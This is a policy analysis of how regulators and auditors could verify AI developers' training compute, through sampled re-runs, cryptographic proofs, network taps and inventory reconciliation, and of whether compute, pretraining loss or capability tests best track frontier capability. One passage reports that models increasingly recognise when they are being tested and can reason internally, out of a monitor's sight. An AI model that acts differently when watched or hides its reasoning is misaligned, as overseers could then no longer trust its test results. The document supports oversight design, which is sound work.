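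The compute needed for an audit depends on the length of the segments. If a run has a million steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100, there are 10,000 segments. Re-running 300 of them takes 3 per cent of the original compute and has a 95 per cent chance of exposing a run in which 1 per cent of the segments are false. Re-running 30 takes 0.3 per cent and would probably expose a run in which a tenth are false. The checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters is about 810 gigabytes, not counting the extra records needed to resume training, so 10,000 of them would fill more than 8,000 terabytes. *SciCheck* limits this by deleting checkpoints after every epoch, but a language model may see most of its data only once, so its developer would have to commit and delete more often, perhaps every day.

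An honest re-run may not give exactly the same parameters, because chips add long lists of numbers in varying order and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. *SciCheck* therefore measures how far the re-run ends from the declared checkpoint, relative to how far the parameters moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026), a related method, compares gradients (the adjustments that training calculates) and sets its tolerance from experiments. Any tolerance needs to be loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to catch small changes to the data.

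#### Proofs about the training data

To check the data, an auditor needs proof that each batch came from the declared dataset. The developer can provide this without handing over the whole dataset by using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. To prove that a document belongs to a set of a billion, the developer reveals the document and about 30 hashes.

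In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking large training runs using saved snapshots of a model's parameters, or checkpoints. In the same year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed what they called proof of training data. One of their tests works because a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. If a developer claims that a batch of data came immediately before a checkpoint, the auditor can test whether the model at that checkpoint does unusually well on that batch. They also proposed that the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the order of the data.

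Sampling is much better for verifying amounts of compute than for ruling out a particular data source. If 1 per cent of a run's segments are false, its compute total is probably still close to correct. But if a developer trained on 48 billion undeclared tokens in one block, during a run of 33 trillion, those tokens would occupy about 0.15 per cent of the segments, and a sample of 300 would have only about a one in three chance of hitting them. An auditor enforcing a copyright settlement therefore needs a much larger sample than one enforcing a compute threshold.

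#### Proofs that keep the model secret

Re-running a segment normally means showing the auditor the parameters, code and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by demonstrating mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Until recently, these proofs required too much computation to be practical for training. The overhead was about 500,000 times the original computation, according to one estimate.

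In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they expect to add only 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. It keeps the cost down by proving small random samples instead of the whole run. The developer commits to hashes of intermediate results at every step, while a device under the auditor's control records hashes of the traffic between servers. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves, without revealing the values, that they match both sets of hashes and that sampled pieces of the arithmetic are right. Without the device, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

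Most of the overhead comes from forcing the chips to give identical results every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. They apply the same range to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is a large extrapolation. Their total also leaves out tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer across several chips, for which they have only a proposed solution. Meta used tensor parallelism to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the estimate doesn't yet cover the training run they use as their example.

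The design covers pre-training of dense models, but not mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres, which together account for much of current frontier development. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, but think purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years. *OVIG* gives a less optimistic assessment, describing current proof systems as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

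All these methods prove that a declared run took place as described. They can't show that the developer didn't train another model elsewhere.

### Looking for missing entries

#### Hours missing from known chips

Reconciling the chip-hours in the ledger with the chip inventory is probably the most useful completeness check for chips the auditor already knows about, as long as someone estimates idle time independently. A chip registry would strengthen this check by giving the auditor a chip count that doesn't come from the developer.

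A more ambitious approach is to monitor the data centre's connections to the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving. The operator must later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic. The design covers only known data centres and is not meant to detect hidden ones.

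Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for use between rival states that combines similar network taps with random checks. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, presents the system as a working draft. The verifier receives only signed hashes, and the confidential records never leave the site. When the verifier picks a sample, the operator enters the matching records into a sealed environment that gives an answer in an agreed format. Cankaya wants the equipment to work with existing chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these design targets.

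#### Chips that the auditor doesn't know about

To find unknown users of compute, regulators could require cloud companies to identify any customer above a certain size, including its owners and purpose. Banks do the same to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models. Erben and colleagues think that a European version would face the same obstacle as cloud records, because most of the data centres are abroad.

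The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips is now the main test of customer identification. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI compute. Existing suppliers have ninety days to get a licence, and the government expects about a hundred more applications a year. The rule doesn't currently cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

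A customer who stays below the limit at each of several cloud companies would escape identification unless the companies share information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends a platform for doing so, like those that banks use. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that cloud companies could detect customers who split or modify workloads to avoid regulation.

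Regulators can also look for large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues suggest mapping them using company announcements, chip sales and compulsory reports. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed, so such a rule should specify the number format. Satellite images and electricity data might reveal unreported clusters. The search is easier because few organisations can build a cluster large enough for a frontier training run. Erben and colleagues would reserve the more intrusive methods for companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

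Employees may notice a hidden project before any sensor detects it. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether these are enough for staff at AI developers and cloud companies. They also describe Shavit's 2023 proposal, which would cover both declared and undeclared runs by having chips log their own activity, inspecting the logs regularly, and monitoring chip sales. They think it could be highly effective, but the technology wasn't available in 2025 and the scheme would need cooperation from governments and chipmakers around the world.

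| Method | What it checks | Readiness and cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Declared totals | Usable now, very cheap | Erben and colleagues |
| Cloud records | Declared totals, large customers | Mostly existing data, but legal reach is limited | Erben and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Declared pre-training runs | About 36 months to a proof of concept; estimated 2–10% extra cost | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
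| Network taps with random checks | Missing workloads at known sites | Working draft; target below 10% of hardware cost | Cankaya |
| Chips that log their own activity | Declared and undeclared runs | Not available in 2025 | Erben and colleagues |

### The comparison with nuclear accounting

Proposals for checking compute often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the parts of the IAEA's system: accounts of declared nuclear material, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images.

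The accounts work much like a compute inventory. A plant's operator adds receipts to its opening stock, subtracts shipments, and compares the result with what is physically there. Scales and chemical tests are imprecise, so the two rarely match exactly. Inspectors compare the difference, known as "material unaccounted for", with the expected measurement error, and a difference well beyond that error needs an explanation.

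An auditor could test a compute ledger the same way. The example below uses the company with 100,000 H100-equivalents and assumes a standard deviation for the error in each measurement. In this version, maintenance records and job schedules account for only 1.75 million idle hours in the fortnight.

| | GPU-hours | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|
| Available, from the inventory | 33,600,000 | 170,000 |
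| Logged workloads | 31,248,000 | 310,000 |
| Idle time, estimated separately | 1,752,000 | 260,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **600,000** | **440,000** |

If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 440,000 GPU-hours. The gap is 1.4 times that, so it could easily be due to chance. But if the same gap appears in five fortnights running, it totals 3 million hours. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the combined error grows only to about 980,000 hours, and the total gap is three times that. By then, at 40 per cent utilisation, the missing hours could have produced at most 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor would therefore have a reason to investigate before a hidden model could reach the EU's higher threshold.

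This works only if the errors vary from one fortnight to the next. If the company's method always misses the same kind of idle time, the error grows as fast as the gap and the ratio stays at 1.4. An auditor should therefore spend more effort on finding constant errors than on measuring any single fortnight precisely.

A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the detection of real gaps. If the auditor investigates whenever the gap exceeds twice the error, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every 20 months at each company that reports fortnightly. At three times the error, this would happen less than once in 25 years. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating, faulty software or a stray cosmic ray caused it. The checks won't deter developers who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction. An agreement between states will also soon collapse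 if inspectors treat every anomaly as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

Compute is harder to audit than nuclear material in some important ways. Inspectors can find particles on a swab long after uranium was enriched, but a GPU-hour leaves no such residue. An auditor can reweigh a container but can't remeasure last month's chip time, so the evidence has to be recorded when the work is done. Site visits also help less. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

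Plutonium taken from a plant is also missing from that plant's stock, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours and still have the original. An auditor who finds a hidden training run late may have no way to recover the resulting model, so early detection matters more for compute than the comparison with nuclear material would suggest.

Nuclear material accounting and compute accounting share a problem of scale. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1 per cent would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, roughly enough for ten bombs. In a very large chip fleet, a small percentage error could likewise leave a significant number of chips unaccounted for.

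### How much error each rule can tolerate

Financial auditors call an error material if it is large enough to change a reader's decision. An error in a compute ledger is material if it could hide a breach of the relevant rule.

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic disclosure could withstand the pressure that a mandatory slowdown would put on companies to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under that pressure. If this means 6 per cent of all compute, then for a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation it comes to

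0.06 × (33.6 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.40 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

every fortnight. That would be enough to train a model past 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks. If it means 6 per cent of the capabilities compute, which is 66 per cent of the total in Dean and Larsen's example, reaching 10^25 would take between ten and eleven weeks.

Whether that matters depends on the company's size and the threshold. At the same utilisation, a 90-day training run needs about 3,250 H100-equivalents to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 32,500 to reach 10^26. The table shows how much of the fleet would have to be unexplained to conceal each run.

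| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | Run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 1,300,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

An audit with a 6 per cent error could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at the smaller company, but not one of 10^25 FLOP. It could rule out neither at the larger company, where 6 per cent of the fleet is 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days. A percentage is therefore a poor standard for completeness, and a rule against hidden training should limit unaccounted compute in GPU-hours or FLOP, whatever the company's size.

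How precisely an auditor must check a declared model's compute depends on how close the total is to the threshold. If a company declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure would have to be more than three times higher to pass the EU's higher threshold, so comparing the two estimates and checking them against cloud records should normally be enough. If it declares 9 × 10^24, an understatement of about a tenth would matter, and the auditor would need measured utilisation and perhaps some re-running.

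Enforcing a cap on capabilities research depends mostly on labels. If the cap is 15 per cent and the error is 6 percentage points, a company that reports 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. To be sure of compliance, a regulator would have to insist on a reported share of 9 per cent or less. The same error would hardly matter when checking whether a company had cut its share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen's figure therefore seems good enough to confirm a large shift in resources, but too coarse to enforce a precise cap.

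Some rules require a nearly complete ledger. A developer that has promised not to use a new model for research for 14 days could break the promise with a few hundred GPU-hours, too little to show up in any total. Cankaya expects that checking only total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert development or use, and so wants evidence that can identify every workload. That standard makes sense for an agreement between rival states but would be excessive for deciding which companies must publish a transparency report.

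### Auditors, liability and confidentiality

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. Under its statute, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer pays for the audit, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These limits partly address the worry that auditors will go easy on their clients, although the developer still chooses the auditor.

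The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports, neither of which has to include a compute total. But the law also requires a developer to follow its own published framework, so if the developer promised there to keep a compute ledger, the audit would apparently cover that promise. The audit requirement applies only to developers whose models exceed 10^26 operations, so a company that mistakenly calculated a lower total would not appoint an auditor who might find the error. Someone else, such as the attorney general or a cloud company, would have to notice it.

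It is also unclear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits.

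Both sides may be right about different parts of a compute audit. Accounting firms already count stock, match invoices to deliveries and test samples of transactions, and auditing chips and GPU-hours is not so different. Deciding whether a research project improves a model's capabilities takes people who understand the research, and few of them work outside the companies. A joint team of accountants and technical experts seems the obvious answer. Another option is to place evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that independent organisations such as METR should have continuing access like that of employees, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. These evaluators could watch the company make each ledger entry, which matters because no one can measure compute after it has been used.

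*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates data-centre inspections as deployable now but labour-intensive, and notes that they can't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, and the scale's designers consider it not yet feasible. For the next few years, auditors will therefore have to rely partly on records that the developer controls.

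The penalty for false records therefore matters. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption is fair because honest people will classify some research differently, but it also protects a company that consistently resolves doubtful cases in its own favour. When the bill passed, CBS News reported a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which is 3 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Dean and Larsen prefer financial reports, where misreporting would carry more serious liability. They also recommend explicit statements about misclassified research and outside chips, which would help because a specific false statement is easier to prosecute than an omission.

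Auditors need to see more than the public does. Illinois gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Strict limits on copying could make it hard for an auditor to compare one year's ledger with the next. To help with this, the auditor could take away a hash of each fortnight's log, which would reveal nothing about the log's contents, and use it a year later to check that nobody had altered the original.

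Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and can prove what software it is running, might reduce how much auditors need to see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that some recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, already support it, and considers it usable at a limited scale for less sensitive work. For the most sensitive work, it expects developers and governments would first have to invest heavily in data-centre security. *OVIG* cites research showing that AI workloads on such hardware still face some risks from the chip's design and the host machine, so it treats the hardware's own evidence as important but incomplete.

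## What a correct count does and does not show

If an auditor has confirmed every entry in a company's ledger, a regulator knows how many operations went into each model and how the company divided its chip time. To judge a model's capabilities from these figures, the regulator has to assume that more compute means more capability. This assumption works fairly well for two models that a developer trained in the same way, but developers keep changing how they train.

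### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic progress means better training methods, which let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Estimates of its speed vary by a factor of two. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training costs fall perhaps fourfold a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

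Each rate implies a different lifetime for a fixed threshold. The table uses a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP and assumes each rate stays constant.

| Fall in compute needed per year | FLOP needed after one year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |

Progress may now be faster than these estimates suggest. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026 and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The twofold figure covers all capability gains, including any from larger training runs, so it can't simply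 replace the rates in the table.

Some kinds of training also add more capability per operation than others. Epoch AI gives as the most relevant example reasoning training, which is post-training, often with reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through a problem at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the cause is hard to isolate because heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of inference compute arrived within the same few months. One of its measures, based on tests that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

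OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that compute and capability can move in opposite directions. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Instead, GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord lists GPT-5 among the models that reinforcement learning made dramatically better at hard mathematics and software engineering. He argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that most of its benefit comes from letting models reason for longer.

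Longer reasoning takes more compute every time someone uses the model, and none of the legal thresholds count compute used to answer customers. Two companies could therefore get different abilities from the same model, with the same training total, by setting different limits on its reasoning. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

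### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic provided the clearest evidence of this problem on 4 December 2026. In an article that ITHome describes, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude (ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*).

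A March note by Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model, put its training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, and expected future models to be much bigger. Amodei had already given a similar cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dismissed rumours that it had cost billions.

An accurate ledger would have corrected the outside estimates, but also confirmed that these models did not meet the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its 2026 models, so the company may have trained others above the 10^26 threshold. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer with company-wide duties, such as following a published safety framework. Duties that apply to each frontier model separately would still not cover the models below 10^26, even if one of them were the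 company's most capable.

As an example of the gap, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, outside the scope of regulation. He wants rules to depend on what a model can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run. He acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the compute information, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

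The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models. It is unclear how many, because "below 10^26" is only an upper limit.

### The proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. If he is right, the 10^26 threshold favours efficient developers, and Anthropic's recommendation would reduce its own advantage.

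David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold would cover too many developers. In a 17 October post, quoted in part by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he described a draft bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that smaller firms and independent developers would find compliance costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

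The cost of a training run supports part of his argument. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that today, and more companies will be able to as chips get cheaper.

Sacks's comparison with the frontier is weaker. He said that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times 10^25.

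Who the rule covers also depends on whether it includes a test of company size. Anthropic's recommendation, as McCandlish describes it, is for large developers. If the bill combined the 10^25 threshold with something like the $500 million revenue test in state law, a start-up that spent $14 million on a run would normally be exempt. The rule would apply if the start-up grew large enough, which may be what Sacks means by "eventually". Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal legislation to be a minimum and opposes a broad override of state laws.

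Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about a fixed threshold. As compute gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will exceed it, and as algorithms improve, a growing number of highly capable models will stay below it. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A lower threshold combined with a test of company size seems better than 10^26 alone, although it would still miss a small company with a very efficient method.

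### Important ideas from small experiments

Limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. To investigate how much they need, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions of each model. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough information, he added up the operations in the paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

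Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40 per cent utilisation could do in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Some of these were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model. But researchers sometimes needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

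Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries either.

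Eight H100s running for two weeks use 2,688 GPU-hours. That is 0.008 per cent of the GPU-hours available over the same two weeks to the company with 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier examples. An audit accurate to within 6 per cent could therefore miss 750 projects of that size.

The study has limits that point in different directions:

- It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and much of the later testing at larger scale. The true amount of compute used was higher, perhaps by a lot.
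- Researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully, so the amounts they used may exceed what they needed.
- The sample covers two families of open models and no post-training methods. It also leans towards the developers' own work, since DeepSeek devised 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.
- Each innovation counts equally, however much it improved the models. If the most valuable ones took the most compute, a cap that blocked half of them could prevent more than half of the progress.

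The total compute used has also risen about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continued until 2028, the median would be about 10^24 FLOP, and caps around that level could start to slow progress. The small experiments of the past are therefore weaker evidence about the effects of a cap imposed in 2028 than about those of an earlier cap.

### Pretraining loss

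If compute is a poor guide to capability, a regulator could measure something closer to the model's performance. One candidate is pretraining loss, the model's average prediction error after pre-training, on text that it has not seen. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *n* tokens, the loss is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37 per cent. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47 per cent, and a loss of 0.69 to 50 per cent. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

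*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model, which began to solve important open problems in mathematics, about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

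Unlike a FLOP count, loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient pre-training method. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

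The reason for the change is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that two years of ordinary research came together in one model around March 2026, just as OpenAI resumed larger training runs after a long delay. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a small part to automation. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement, but doubts it himself. A correct compute count for each model would help by showing how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much could be due to better methods.

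#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he doesn't think loss can serve as the main limit. His strongest evidence compares OpenAI's losses with scores on an index that combines many capability tests; ITHome gives the figures. Anthropic adapted the index from one by Epoch AI and added its own tests, so its scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's public ones.

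| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, probably because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

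Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, along with three others. Developers use different test data and training data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so as models approach it, small improvements in loss may bring large gains in ability.

Kaplan also questions whether a limit on pre-training would make models safer. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pre-training had lower misalignment scores: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the trend harder to interpret. He accepts part of Pachocki's concern, because a model with stronger pre-training can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it where a monitor could read it.

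A cumulative FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, but it does not reflect better methods of any kind. Loss does reflect better pre-training methods.

### Capability tests and measures of company size

Kaplan would rely on other measures: capability tests after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Capability tests come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know. They would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which neither loss nor pre-training compute does.

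Capability tests also have drawbacks, since they come only after training and go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found those abilities increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Results also depend on which models testers can reach. Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration in capabilities from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A regulator that tested only released models would have missed this difference, but a complete ledger would at least show that the internal models existed.

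Rules can also depend on a company's finances. *AI #179 Part 2*, by Mowshowitz, says the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Revenue is easy to audit, and total AI spending includes research that isn't counted toward any particular model. A financial test would also still cover a large company if its training became more efficient.

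A financial test is weak because companies can follow the leaders cheaply. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for much less money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American companies. They learn through distillation, by adopting efficiency gains that others have proved, and by training on the same specialised datasets. A follower's spending and compute would not show how much it had gained this way.

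### A first filter and a measure of research effort

None of the alternatives replaces compute as a way to decide, before training, which planned models deserve attention. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute in this limited role, followed by capability tests. Some false alarms are acceptable in a filter, because they lead only to an unnecessary test or report. Missed models are more serious, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that a 10^26 filter already misses some frontier models. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, or also cover any model with a high test score, whatever its compute.

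Accurate counts would make it easier to choose the new number. If a developer's latest model used a quarter of the compute of last year's and matched it on a fixed set of tests, the developer's methods would have become about four times as efficient on those tests. Anthropic makes a similar argument for publishing its measurements. In a statement quoted by Infobae, it says that understanding how companies produce models improves the chance of relating inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities.

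Compute may measure a company's total research effort better than it measures one model. McCandlish describes compute as an important foundation for AI research, even though better algorithms account for much of the recent progress. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They would rather count too much work as capabilities work than too little, and they think it is unimportant how a company classifies activities that use very little compute.

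Barnett's results cast doubt on that last judgement, since some of the most important ideas in AI came from activities that used very little compute. But researchers don't know which experiments will succeed. If only one idea in a hundred works, finding it takes the compute used to test all hundred, and a company with less research compute will find fewer ideas that work. Total research compute would then track progress even though each successful experiment was small. The strength of that relationship is uncertain because Barnett could not count the failed experiments.

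The relationship between research compute and progress may also change as AI takes over research. Infobae reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development since August 2026. If AI agents learn to choose better experiments, the same number of GPU-hours will produce more progress. A regulator that held research compute constant would limit one input to research without knowing how fast the research was progressing.

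### What data counts add

Training compute already depends on the number of tokens processed, so a total token count adds less information than it might seem to. Anyone who knows a dense model's training compute and token count can work out its size from the formula C = 6ND, which helps in estimating how widely the model could spread. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, and so does one with 20 billion parameters trained on 83 trillion. The smaller model needs about a fifth as much compute per token to run, so the same chips could process roughly five times as many tokens with it. But the token count is not enough to determine which model is more capable.

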